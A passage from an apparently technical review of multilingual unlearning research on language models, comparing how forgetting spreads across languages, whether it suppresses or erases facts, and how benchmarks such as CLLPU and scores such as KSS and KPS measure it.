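Xiang and colleagues class English and Chinese as having high coverage in the models' original training, and German, Russian and Turkish as having lower coverage. They report that unlearning tends to transfer more strongly from the high-coverage languages. One explanation they suggest is that smaller models do much of their processing in a shared space tied to a privileged language.

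English fits this claim, since unlearning in English lowered the scores for facts learned in the other four languages by an average of 27 points. Chinese doesn't, because its average was only 8 points, lower than German (14) and Russian (9) and higher only than Turkish (5). Turkish also has a higher average than Chinese if the comparison leaves out the facts learned in Chinese, which resisted unlearning in every other language. In the version of Qwen that learned the facts in all five languages, the averages were 30 for English, 24 for German, 20 for Turkish, 14 for Chinese and 11 for Russian.

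A shortage of Chinese training text is an unlikely reason, because *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes Qwen2.5 as grounded primarily in Chinese and English. Xiang and colleagues qualify their claim by saying that transfer is stronger to languages that share the source language's script or family, but no other language in the experiment shares either with Chinese. Adding Japanese, which uses many Chinese characters, would test the qualified claim.

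The Gemma results are less informative about coverage, because Chinese may not be a high-coverage language in that model. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on the model, says that the 9B version was trained on 8 trillion tokens of "primarily-English data". Unlearning in Chinese was again weak, with an average fall of 14 points, compared with 66 for English.

The two models differ more in how much unlearning in English affects facts learned in Chinese, which lost 42 points in Gemma and none in Qwen. A model trained extensively on Chinese might process Chinese facts more independently of English, while a mostly English model might rely on English to process them. If so, high coverage would protect a language from unlearning in other languages without making it a good source. Two models are too few to establish this, especially as they also differ in size and design.

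Skow and colleagues found broader evidence that English has a special role. They taught small models the TOFU facts in six languages, then made the models unlearn them in one. Unlearning in English removed the most knowledge from the other five languages in eight of nine combinations of model and language set, and unlearning in Indonesian removed the most in the ninth. English was the most effective even for a Qwen model with a language set that included Chinese. But unlearning in English still left between 64% and 77% of the removable knowledge in the other languages. They also found that Russian and Chinese were among the hardest languages to remove knowledge from, which is consistent with the small falls for both in Qwen.

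The languages did not divide neatly into strong and weak sources of transfer. English affected German and Turkish much more than they affected English, but between English and Russian the drops were 10 and 13 points, with overlapping ranges. Turkish lost more than the other language in all four of its pairs, which could mean that a language with lower coverage is easier to disrupt. But Russian, which Xiang and colleagues also place in the lower-coverage group, did not show this pattern.

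### What the language of learning changes

Xiang and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that separate teaching in each language caused the low transfer in the ten-language experiment, because transfer in their results was overall no weaker after such teaching. When Qwen had learned the facts in all five languages, unlearning in English lowered the scores by 45 points in German, 49 in Turkish, 19 in Russian and 8 in Chinese. When it had learned them in only one of these languages, the scores fell by 41, 55, 10 and 0 points, respectively.

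The language of learning did matter when a model could answer in a language in which it had never learned the facts. Gemma, unlike Qwen, sometimes did this well. The table shows the five such cases in which its starting score was above 40.

| Taught in | Asked in | Score before | Change after unlearning in the language of teaching | Change after unlearning in the language of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
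| English | German | 86 | −73 | −49 |
| Russian | German | 62 | −48 | −19 |
| German | English | 53 | −48 | −37 |
| English | Russian | 47 | −40 | −21 |
| Chinese | Russian | 47 | −40 | −25 |

In every case, unlearning in the language the model was taught in worked better than unlearning in the language of the questions. The same was true in nine of the ten equivalent comparisons with gradient ascent and NPO. The German answers apparently depended on what the model had learned in English, and unlearning in German left part of that intact.

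Lu and Koehn found the opposite when they asked questions in English: unlearning in English worked, but unlearning in the original language did not. The results may differ because all of Lu and Koehn's models received extra English training, while Xiang and colleagues' single-language models received none.

In both studies, combining languages helped. In the Qwen model that knew the facts in all five languages, unlearning in English, German or Russian alone lowered the Chinese score by 7 or 8 points. Unlearning in all three together lowered it by 68 points, with a range of ±18. The Chinese score for the retained authors fell by only 1 point. Training on three languages probably also involved about three times as many updates, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. A run with three times as many passes in English alone would show how much.

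### Why unlearning in a weak language can harm a strong one

The Qwen model that learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when asked in English, but unlearning in English lowered its score in Turkish by 55 points. This seems odd at first, because the model seemed to know hardly any of the facts in English.

Xiang and colleagues' explanation is that the model retrieves the fact when asked in English but can't put the answer into English. Training on the English question could therefore still interfere with the process that supports the Turkish answer.

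They tested this by telling the model to answer in the language it had been taught in, as in the earlier German example. If the model had not understood the question, the instruction should not have helped. The table shows the gain in Qwen's score compared with letting it answer in the language of the question.

| Taught in, and told to answer in | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Asked in German | Asked in Russian | Asked in Turkish |
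|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | | +29 | +61 | +30 | +27 |
| Chinese | +11 | | +10 | +12 | +12 |
| German | +33 | +22 | | +5 | +18 |
| Russian | +20 | +8 | +15 | | +7 |
| Turkish | +33 | +11 | +22 | +17 | |

The score rose for every pair. When the model had learned the facts in Turkish, adding an instruction to answer in Turkish raised its score on English questions by 33 points, so it could recall at least some of those facts when asked in English. The gains were smallest for facts learned in Chinese, which were also the facts whose recall did not fall after unlearning in other languages.

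Skow and colleagues found the same bottleneck on a much larger scale. They taught models from three families in one language at a time and tested them in 173 other combinations of language and script. Learning raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.82 in the language the models were taught in. The rise was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when the answer had to be in that language too.

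Two studies of how models recall facts suggest that a model can retrieve the right answer in English but fail to translate it. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) finds that models first retrieve a fact through mechanisms centred on English, then translate the answer in later layers. Sometimes the translation fails, and sometimes the model never forms the correct English answer. *PolyFact* (2026) gives an example in Spanish, where a model retrieved "London" but failed to produce "Londres". If models use English-centred stages to answer in many languages, this might also explain why English is such an effective source language for unlearning.

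For each language pair, Xiang and colleagues then compared the gain from asking in language A and answering in language B with the transfer of forgetting, measured as the fall in B after unlearning in A. The correlation over the 20 pairs was 0.50, so the gains account for about a quarter of the variation in transfer. The two are only loosely linked. For example, asking in German about facts learned in English produced the largest gain, but unlearning in German lowered the score on those facts by only 17 points.

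Part of the correlation comes from the four pairs in which the model had learned in Chinese, where both gains and transfer were low. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.40. The 20 pairs are also not independent, because they all come from the same five languages. The result supports the idea that shared access to a fact helps forgetting spread, but something else must determine much of how far it spreads.

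### What changed inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, its internal state at that point. Xiang and colleagues took the state at the last token of the question and compared pairs of states, $h$ and $h'$, with cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h,h') = \frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

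In the Qwen model that had learned the facts in English, English questions and their translations produced similar internal states through most of the layers. The similarity dropped sharply in the last layers, as the model prepared to write in different languages. Telling the model to answer every question in English made this drop much smaller. The difference between languages therefore seems to arise mainly when the model turns its internal state into words.

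Unlearning left the similarity between languages almost unchanged in the early and middle layers. Xiang and colleagues also compared the model's states for the same question before and after unlearning. The two states remained very similar for about the first two-thirds of the layers and then diverged. They conclude that unlearning leaves the space shared by the languages largely intact and acts mainly in the later layers, where the model produces its answer.

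Unlearning barely changed the early and middle layers for four of the languages, but this was less true for Chinese. The model's states for Chinese questions before and after unlearning were already clearly separate by layer 10, and their averages moved unusually far apart between about layers 8 and 18.

The layer results also mean that the explanation of the puzzle about weak languages must change. Xiang and colleagues say at one point that unlearning in a weak language disrupts the representations it shares with a strong one, but their comparison shows those representations mostly unchanged. Both findings would fit if English and Turkish questions lead to similar states in the middle of the model, and unlearning teaches the later layers to respond to such states with a refusal. A Turkish question would then trigger the refusal too, without damage to the shared state.

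This version might also explain the effect of script, though nobody has tested this directly. Languages with the same alphabet share many of the fragments from which the model builds its answers, so a change to the answering stage in English could affect Turkish more than Russian.

### Suppression or erasure

Xiang and colleagues interpret their findings as suppression rather than erasure. Erasing the facts would be expected to change the part of the model that retrieves them, but the layer comparison showed little change before the later layers. The strongest evidence is that about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma could be recovered, so that knowledge must still have been in the models.

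Some suppression is unsurprising with this method, because the training explicitly rewards refusals. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains why a model can still hold a fact it doesn't output. It divides the model into a main body, which builds the internal states, and a decoder, which turns them into text. Making the decoder insensitive to a fact can remove almost all information about it from the output, but the information in the internal states depends only on the main body, so changes to the decoder cannot remove it. This shows that suppression is possible, but not that it happened here, because Xiang and colleagues' training could change every weight in the model.

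The similarity measures alone can't show whether the model uses the same facts, because, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge, two states can point in similar directions even when it doesn't. Even unrelated questions produced high similarity, so the researchers interpret only the differences between layers and between versions of the model.

A fact might also occupy a very small part of a state. Suppose it adds a component at right angles to everything else and one-tenth as long. Removing the fact completely would leave a cosine similarity of

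$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.1^2}} \approx 0.995$$

On a graph, this would look like no change. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen (2025) warns of this kind of error, because networks represent some features much more strongly than others, and simple features often dominate. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found in experiments on small networks that the similarity of internal states can differ from the similarity of what the networks compute, including when measured by cosine.

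Another limitation is that Xiang and colleagues looked only at the last token of the question. If a model retrieves facts at the author's name and passes them to the last token in later layers, damage at the name would show up at the last token only in those layers. A late change there therefore doesn't prove that unlearning acted late. The last layers would also differ after genuine erasure, because the model would give a different answer. Repeating the comparison at the tokens of the author's name would help to separate these possibilities.

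Xiang and colleagues report, as further evidence of suppression, that the unlearned model's states did not return to those of the original pretrained model. But even perfect forgetting of the two authors should not have restored those states, because the pretrained model had never learned about the other 198 authors either and had no practice with this kind of question. The proper reference is a retain-only model, trained on just those 198 authors, which they did not include in this comparison.

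Even comparisons with a retain-only model need careful interpretation. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) made such a comparison on TOFU and found that gradient ascent and NPO left a model's predictions at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.7 to 1.2 from the reference, compared with about 0.1 for methods that move the model back towards an earlier state. The study attributes the larger distances to excessive forgetting, so a large distance doesn't show that the model retains the facts. Matching answers don't prove erasure either. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) cites work in which unlearned models behaved as intended but had internal states close to those of the model before unlearning, or different from those of a retrained one.

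Suppression and erasure may also be stages of the same process. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moved a model's weights in small steps along a straight line from the original model to the unlearned one. The model first stopped reproducing the exact text and lost the underlying knowledge only later. Xiang and colleagues made five passes through 40 questions and may have stopped at the earlier stage. Longer training might erase more but could also do more damage to the knowledge the model should keep. The results may also differ for facts from a model's original training, because Xiang and colleagues tested only facts they had added themselves.

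## Forgetting everywhere or in one language only

The experiments so far counted the spread of forgetting to other languages as a success. Some requests, however, might call for removing a fact in only one language. In September 2026, Pengyang Shao and colleagues published *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, which introduced a benchmark for both goals called CLLPU (Cross-Lingual and Language-Bound Protocol for LLM Unlearning). They conclude that with six current methods, forgetting remains incomplete when it should reach every language and spreads too far when it should stay in one.

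Their results support the second claim better than the first. On average, the unlearned models gave the targeted facts in other languages less often than a model that had never learned them. Much of this apparent transfer was damage that also removed facts the models should have kept.

### What each goal is for

A request to erase a person's home address requires a model to forget the address in every language. Shao and colleagues call this common-goal forgetting, which is what unlearning usually means.

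In language-conditioned forgetting, the model should stop giving a fact in one chosen language and keep giving it in the others. The closest real-world requests are limited by territory rather than language. In *Google (Territorial scope of de-referencing)* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine that grants a person's request to remove links from search results is in principle required to remove them only from its versions for EU member states. The court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019), adds that the search engine must discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through its other versions.

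Language is a poor substitute for territory, because people in France can ask questions in English and many French speakers live outside the EU. A publisher that owns only the German translation of a book might request forgetting in German alone, but that request would concern the book's wording, while CLLPU tests knowledge of facts.

For this goal, Shao and colleagues assigned each topic to one language for a legal, cultural, diplomatic or similar reason. People familiar with the region or culture then reviewed these reasons. Shao and colleagues say the assignments are not legal determinations or universal cultural judgements.

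### How the benchmark works

The facts are real but recent. Each topic is an event, discovery, product or similar subject that dates from after 23 July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, so the model is unlikely to have met it in its original training. The researchers then took these steps:

1. They paired each target topic with a close neighbour that the model should remember. Hurricane Helene can be paired with Hurricane Milton, for example, and the opening ceremony of the 2024 Summer Olympics with the closing ceremony. There are 50 pairs of topics for forgetting everywhere and 30 for forgetting in one language.
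2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted facts from the Wikipedia page on each topic, and a program matched them one to one by the type of relation and the type of answer. A casualty figure for one hurricane would go with a casualty figure for the other. This produced 500 pairs of facts for the first goal and 300 for the second.
3. Gemini wrote a main question and three rewordings for each fact, then translated them from English into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Spanish, Swahili and Thai. Human reviewers checked 2,000 of the translations and accepted them all.
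4. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the facts in all ten languages, using only the main questions, so the benchmark has no held-out languages.
5. They took each language in turn as the source and trained the model to forget the targets and keep the neighbours, using text in that language only. They then asked every question in all ten languages.

Like TOFU's retained authors, the neighbours help to distinguish forgetting from general damage, but they match the targets fact by fact.

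The six methods include gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO. A fourth, SimNPO, works without NPO's frozen reference copy. With $L$ for the average loss per token on an answer to be forgotten, it minimises

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(L-\delta)}}$$

Shao and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1, which corresponds to a normalised answer probability of about 0.37. Below that probability, the push to forget weakens quickly. With $\beta = 3.5$, one of the two values they tried, the push falls to 3% of its maximum at a probability of 0.14. The other two methods, BalDRO-NPO and BalDRO-SimNPO, put more weight on the facts in each batch that the model has forgotten least.

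The main scores compare the model's written answer with the expected one. Exact match, the strictest, is the share of answers identical to the expected answer after minor clean-up. ROUGE-L measures how many words the two answers share in the same order. A third score compares their meanings, but it is hard to interpret because the correct answers to a target question and its matched neighbour question score about 0.5 against each other. A model could therefore score about 0.5 with a plausible but wrong answer.

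### Whether forgetting everywhere is incomplete

The table shows exact-match scores for the first goal, averaged over the ten source languages. Good unlearning lowers the scores in the two target columns to those of the retain-only model and leaves the two neighbour columns unchanged. The retain-only model learned the neighbours but never the targets.

| | Targets, source language | Targets, other languages | Neighbours, source language | Neighbours, other languages |
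|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Retain-only model | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Gradient difference | 0.020 | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.105 |
| NPO | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.684 | 0.283 |
| SimNPO | 0.031 | 0.065 | 0.730 | 0.324 |
| BalDRO-NPO | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.691 | 0.262 |
| BalDRO-SimNPO | 0.031 | 0.058 | 0.729 | 0.308 |

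With all six methods, the targets score higher in other languages than in the source language, so the effect weakens as it spreads. Shao and colleagues therefore call the forgetting incomplete. But every method's average accuracy in other languages is already below the 7% that the retain-only model gets by guessing. The highest average ROUGE-L in other languages is 0.16, which is also below the retain-only model's 0.21. On average, then, no knowledge of the targets remains to be removed.

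The methods therefore went too far, and another test confirms this for the source language. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's confidence to guess whether it was trained on a particular example. Shao and colleagues compared the targets with facts the model had never seen. A score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance, and a score near 1 means the targets nearly always look more familiar than the unseen facts.

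Across four versions of the attack, the original model scored 0.93 to 0.97 and the retain-only model 0.44 to 0.48. NPO scored only 0.19 to 0.23, so the forgotten facts appeared less familiar than facts absent from the model's training data. This does not protect privacy, because an attacker who knows the pattern can reverse the test and identify the unlearned facts. Gradient ascent came close to 0.5, but it destroyed the neighbours along with the targets, as the table shows.

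Forgetting was incomplete between some pairs of languages, which the averages don't show. After unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference, the targets still had a ROUGE-L score of 0.519 in English, far above the retain-only average of 0.21. After unlearning in English, they scored 0.009 in Bengali. Gradient ascent brought the targets' scores close to zero in every language when the source language was English or Japanese, but when the source was Arabic, the average score in the other languages was 0.221.

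Skow and colleagues found a similar spread among 173 other combinations of language and script. Gradient difference removed on average 110% of the removable knowledge, so it pushed the answers below the retain-only level. Yet only 71% of the languages had lost at least 90% of that knowledge, and the language that retained the most in each model kept 26% on average. Someone who can choose the language of the question needs only one language that retains the fact, so an average is a poor measure of whether the fact can still be retrieved.

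In CLLPU, asking in other ways recovered little of the unlearned knowledge. Rewording the main questions changed the ROUGE-L scores for the targets by between −3.7 and +1.6 points. Scores for the neighbours fell by up to 20.7 points in the source language, so testing only with the training questions would have underestimated the damage. Requiring the model to answer in a different language from the question lowered the average score for the targets from 0.066 to 0.024, but scores for the neighbours fell too, so part of the drop came from the difficulty of switching languages.

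### How much of the transfer is damage

NPO and the three methods related to it kept the neighbours almost intact in the source language but not elsewhere. With NPO, the score for neighbouring facts in other languages fell from 0.70 to 0.28. If the targets suffered the same general damage as their neighbours, the forgetting specific to the targets is the difference between the two falls:

$$(0.700 - 0.033) - (0.701 - 0.283) \approx 0.25$$

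On this calculation, collateral damage accounts for about 63% of the apparent transfer with NPO. The result is 0.23 to 0.26 for the related methods, 0.05 for gradient difference and zero for gradient ascent. These figures may understate the specific forgetting, because some of the targets lost to general damage might have been forgotten even without it.

The training helps to explain why unlearning damaged neighbouring facts mainly in other languages. When Arabic was the source, the model was trained on the neighbouring facts in Arabic, but nothing protected them in German or Thai. Shao and colleagues also chose the settings and stopping point for each run based only on the target and neighbouring facts in the source language, so a setting could be chosen even if it badly damaged the neighbouring facts in every other language.

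This explanation is incomplete if the ten-language TOFU experiment also trained on its retain set only in the source language, because answers about the retained authors in that experiment kept about 90% of their probability in other languages. But that experiment had 99 retained authors for every forgotten one, while CLLPU has one neighbouring fact for every target. The neighbours in CLLPU also resemble the targets more closely, and the two experiments used different measures, so the results are hard to compare directly.

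Some of the apparent loss may also come from how it is measured. In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a model that, after unlearning, answered an English question with the Spanish word "lobos" instead of the correct "wolves". Exact match and ROUGE-L would count such an answer as lost knowledge, although the model still had the fact.

English was a much better source than the average suggests. Shao and colleagues had another language model judge whether the answers were correct, but only for unlearning in English. After unlearning with NPO for the first goal, the score in the other nine languages fell from 0.77 to 0.04 for the targets but only from 0.77 to 0.60 for the neighbours. The difference between the two falls is 0.55, so most of the transfer from English was specific to the targets. The judge is a different measure from exact match, but it applies equally to targets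 and neighbours. Earlier experiments had also found English to be an unusually strong source.

How far forgetting spreads also depends on when training stops. Skow and colleagues, who also used SimNPO, stopped each run once the source languages had covered on average 95% of the distance to the retain-only level. When they unlearned in a single language, 72% to 88% of the removable knowledge remained in the other languages, averaged over source languages and depending on the model and language set. In CLLPU, SimNPO went past the retain-only level in the source language, and almost nothing remained in the other languages. The two studies used different models and facts, and Skow and colleagues measured probability instead of written answers. Still, if CLLPU's runs had stopped at the retain-only level, they would probably have removed less of the target knowledge in other languages and done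 less damage.

A rule that protects retained facts in several languages can also prevent forgetting. Hwang and colleagues unlearned in four languages at once and looked for settings that kept at least 90% of the retained answers' probability in those four. With NPO, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 9% of the forget-set questions correctly after being trained to forget 1% of the invented people in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai. Gemma3-12B still answered all the forget-set questions correctly after being trained to forget 5% of the people in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans.

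The most direct way to make a model forget a fact in every language is to unlearn it in every language, but this has a drawback too. Skow and colleagues tested this on nine models that each knew six languages. On average, models disclosed a fact they were meant to forget in full in 55% of answers after unlearning in English alone, and in 14% after unlearning in every language. The share of answers that were gibberish rose from 3% to 17%.

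### Forgetting in one language only

For the second goal, scores on the targets should be low in the source language and stay high in the others. The table again gives exact-match scores, but it has no retain-only model because it is unclear what such a model should have learned.

| | Targets, source language | Targets, other languages | Neighbours, source language | Neighbours, other languages |
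|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.792 | 0.756 | 0.790 | 0.746 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.053 |
| Gradient difference | 0.024 | 0.116 | 0.212 | 0.206 |
| NPO | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.724 | 0.249 |
| SimNPO | 0.046 | 0.092 | 0.777 | 0.258 |
| BalDRO-NPO | 0.013 | 0.063 | 0.753 | 0.268 |
| BalDRO-SimNPO | 0.034 | 0.088 | 0.768 | 0.255 |

All six methods failed. Gradient difference was the best at keeping the targets in other languages, but it preserved 15% of their original score and lost most of the neighbours in every language.

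The failure was thorough even though each run had few targets to remove. This goal has 300 targets, an average of 30 per source language, while every run for the first goal had 500. With Arabic as the source, NPO left the neighbours with a ROUGE-L score of 0.596 in Arabic and an average of 0.030 in the other nine languages, so a check in Arabic alone would have missed nearly all of the damage.

With English as the source, the methods failed for a different reason: the targeted facts were also forgotten in other languages. SimNPO lowered the judging model's scores for the targets in the other nine languages from 0.85 to 0.17, while scores for the neighbours fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. The model had lost the targeted facts but kept its general ability to answer such questions in those languages. Shao and colleagues also conclude that the main problem in these English runs was unintended transfer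 of forgetting rather than a general loss of ability.

However, the design made success unlikely. The methods trained the model in essentially the same way for both goals, using targets and neighbours in the source language. Nothing in the training rewarded the model for keeping the targets in the other nine languages, even for the second goal. If forgetting spreads under such training, a method does better on the first goal and worse on the second, so no method could do well on both. The results therefore show that forgetting does not stay in one language by itself, but leave open whether developers can confine it.

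An obvious next test would be to add the targets in the other nine languages to the retain set. Training would then reinforce the facts about the opening ceremony in German while removing them in Arabic. This would require translations of every target, and training on the other languages might restore some of the facts in Arabic. Another option would be to remove only the weights specific to one language. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* argues for methods of this kind, which work on a model's weights directly.

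### Why a reading test can miss the damage

Developers often check for side effects with a general benchmark. Shao and colleagues used Belebele (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023, *The Belebele Benchmark*), which has 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages, in 122 language variants. Bandarkar and colleagues designed the questions, each with four possible answers, to be answerable from the passage without outside knowledge.

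A model can therefore lose everything it has stored about Hurricane Milton and still do well, as long as it can read. It also doesn't need to write a sentence, because Shao and colleagues took the answer label to which the model gave the highest probability. For the second goal, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on Belebele only from 81% to 79%, the best result of the six methods. The same models answered 3% of the neighbour questions correctly in the source language and 5% in the others, down from 79% and 75% before unlearning.

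The two tests can also rank methods in opposite orders. For the first goal, gradient difference scored higher than NPO on Belebele (72% against 57%), but NPO kept far more of the neighbouring facts. The original model scored 81% on Belebele and guessing would give 25%, so NPO's score suggests that the damage extended well beyond the neighbouring facts, to the model's ability to read or to answer in the required form.

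Unlearning harmful content leaves similar gaps. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) took keywords from the text to be forgotten and wrote harmless questions around them. If the text explained how to mix chemicals for a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. The unlearning methods they studied had done well on standard benchmarks, but an unlearned model received the lowest possible quality score on as many as 75% of these questions, which the original model could answer. When Ko and colleagues added the lost knowledge to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, new gaps appeared. A fixed set of neighbours, such as CLLPU's, could also miss such gaps.

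### Whether confined forgetting counts as unlearning

Shao and colleagues explain why a retain-only model cannot be the standard for the second goal. If they removed a fact from the training data in every language, the new model would lack it even in the languages where it should be kept. If they removed it only in Arabic, the model might still learn it from the other nine languages and produce it in Arabic, as false news spread between languages in Lu and Koehn's models.

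Forgetting in one language only can therefore require something that deleting the data would not achieve. A model never trained on the Arabic text might still answer in Arabic, but to pass the test, a model has to suppress a fact it still stores. Shao and colleagues accept this. They call the second goal a "stress test of propagation control" and do not claim that passing it would mean the underlying knowledge is gone.

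Forgetting confined to one language would count as unlearning for questions in that language under the broad definition, which only requires the model to stop giving out a fact. But it is designed to suppress the fact, and it would not satisfy a person with a right to have data deleted, because the fact stays available in the other languages. It is closer to the remedy in the Google case, where the search engine removes a link from some of its results and the page stays online.

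For a model that people use through a company's website, filtering questions by language and subject might achieve the same result without changing any weights, and so without harming the model's knowledge of related facts. The filter would not work for an open model, because people who run their own copy can remove it, whereas a change to the weights would be harder to undo.

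## Checking whether a fact is gone from every language at once

Most of the experiments so far tested each language separately and averaged the results over many facts, which can make unlearning look more complete than it is. In the made-up example below, a model was meant to forget five facts about an invented person. A dash means the model no longer gives the right answer.

| Fact | English | German | Hebrew | Tamil | Albanian |
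|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | answered | – | – | – | – |
| Occupation | – | answered | – | – | – |
| Hobby | – | – | answered | – | – |
| Education | – | – | – | answered | – |
| Home city | – | – | – | – | answered |

Suppose a model is trained to forget five facts about a person but still recalls a different one in each of five languages. It has forgotten 80% of the facts in each language, yet someone who asks in all five can recover every fact. If the model had instead kept only the person's occupation, but in every language, the score for each language would still be 80% forgotten, although only one fact would be recoverable.

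The problem gets worse with more languages. If a model forgets 95% of the facts in each of ten languages, it could retain a different 5% in each, leaving up to half of all the facts available in at least one language.

### Two scores that follow each fact

In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues treat a fact as one item that a model can express in many languages. They first give each fact $i$ a forgetting score across a set of languages $\mathcal{L}$:

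$$S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} s_{i,\ell}$$

Here $s_{i,\ell}$ is either the length-normalised probability of the correct answer in language $\ell$, or a score of 1 for a right written answer and 0 for a wrong one. To mark the written answers, the researchers translated them into English and had GPT-4o-mini compare them with the correct answers. In the table above, every fact has a forgetting score of 0.8.

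The Knowledge Separability Score (KSS) measures how well the forgetting scores separate the facts to forget from the facts to keep. It has two versions. KSS-ROC is the area under a standard curve for judging classifiers, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen forget-set fact has a higher score than a randomly chosen retain-set fact, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{KSS-ROC} = P(S_{\text{forget}} > S_{\text{retain}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{forget}} = S_{\text{retain}})$$

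A value of 1 means perfect separation. A model that treats both groups alike, as it should before unlearning, scores about 0.5.

KSS-PR ranks all the facts from most to least forgotten. At each rank, precision is the share of facts up to that rank that belong to the forget set, and recall is the share of the forget set found so far. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Without unlearning, the score is about equal to the forget set's share of the data, so 0.01 if the model should forget 1% of the facts.

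The two versions can differ sharply when the forget set is small. Suppose there are 38 facts to forget and 3,762 to keep, and all 38 have higher forgetting scores than 95% of the facts to keep. KSS-ROC is then 0.95. The remaining 5%, about 188 retained facts, rank above the whole forget set, so the model has damaged many more facts than it should have forgotten. Precision therefore never exceeds 17%, and KSS-PR is only about 0.09.

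The Knowledge Persistence Score (KPS) starts from the facts that seem to be gone in one language and checks whether they survive in others. Let $F(\ell_1)$ be the forget-set facts that the model gets wrong in language $\ell_1$, and let $a_{i,\ell_2}$ be 1 if it still answers fact $i$ correctly in language $\ell_2$ and 0 if it doesn't. For one pair of languages,

$$\text{ps}(\ell_1,\ell_2) = \frac{1}{|F(\ell_1)|}\sum_{i \in F(\ell_1)} a_{i,\ell_2}$$

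If a model has forgotten ten facts in English and still answers three of them in Albanian, persistence from English to Albanian is 3/10, or 0.3. The full score for a starting language averages this over a set $\mathcal{L}_2$ of other languages:

$$\text{KPS}(\ell_1,\mathcal{L}_2) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_2|}\sum_{\ell_2 \in \mathcal{L}_2}\text{ps}(\ell_1,\ell_2)$$

In the table above, the model has forgotten four facts in English and still answers one of them in each of the other languages, so the score is 0.25. In the alternative case, where only the occupation survives, the score is 0. The scores differ even though the two models look identical when each language is checked separately.

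The score averages over pairs, so a score of 0.25 does not show that all five facts are still available. A broken model that answers nothing in any language would get a perfect 0, so the score is only useful alongside a check on the retained facts.

### Results with two held-out languages

Hwang and colleagues invented 200 people and wrote 19 questions about each, for a total of 3,800 questions in each of ten languages. They taught the facts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in English, Chinese, German, Russian, Bengali, Hebrew, Tamil and Albanian, and used Afrikaans and Spanish only for testing. They kept the English spelling of names in every language so the model did not have to match names across scripts.

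They also unlearned in all eight training languages at once, so their results show whether forgetting spreads from eight languages to two more, but not how it spreads from one language to another. The next table covers the smallest task, forgetting two people. The separability scores use probabilities, and persistence is the average over the eight starting languages. Pruning removes parts of the network that respond more strongly to the forget set than to the retain set.

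| Method | KSS-ROC, training / held-out | KSS-PR, training / held-out | Persistence in other training languages / held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.89 / 0.57 | 0.39 / 0.01 | 0.46 / 0.19 |
| Gradient difference | 0.91 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.02 | 0.40 / 0.16 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 0.96 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.02 | 0.19 / 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.99 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.03 | 0.15 / 0.10 |
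| Pruning | 0.91 / 0.76 | 0.12 / 0.07 | 0.09 / 0.04 |

Pruning has the lowest persistence, but its KSS-PR of 0.12 in the training languages shows that it also removed many facts about people the model should have remembered. NPO was far better at separating the facts to forget from the facts to keep, though on average 15% of the facts that the model had lost in one training language were still available in each of the others.

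All the methods separated the facts less well in the held-out languages. Hwang and colleagues conclude that unlearning is harder there, but another possible reason is that the model never knew all the facts in Afrikaans and Spanish. If the model could not recall a retained fact before unlearning, that fact looks forgotten afterwards, which lowers both separability scores even if unlearning worked. Comparing only the facts that the model could recall in those languages beforehand would remove this ambiguity. This gap in knowledge probably also explains why persistence is lower in the held-out languages, since the model knew fewer facts in them to begin with.

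Forgetting more people was harder. With NPO, KSS-ROC in the training languages fell from 0.99 for two people to 0.89 for six and 0.65 for ten, while average persistence rose from 0.15 to 0.37 and then dipped to 0.31. With gradient ascent, average persistence rose from 0.46 to 0.66 and then to 0.88. In every run, the researchers chose the point at which the average probability of the retained answers first exceeded 0.83, so the larger tasks were not given a looser limit on damage to retained answers. NPO gave similar results for two people on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with a KSS-ROC of 0.99 in the training languages and 0.72 in the held-out ones.

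English was the most reliable language for checking. After the model had unlearned six people with NPO, it could still give, on average, 17% of the facts lost in English when asked in another training language, compared with 44% of those lost in Hebrew or Tamil. This share was lowest for English in 13 of the 15 combinations of method and forget-set size, and lowest for Albanian, by one percentage point, in the other two. One likely reason is that the model answers best in English, so it can seldom give a fact in another language if it can't give it in English. The model had unlearned the facts in the other languages too, so these results don't show that unlearning in English alone would be enough.

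### Twelve languages and two settings

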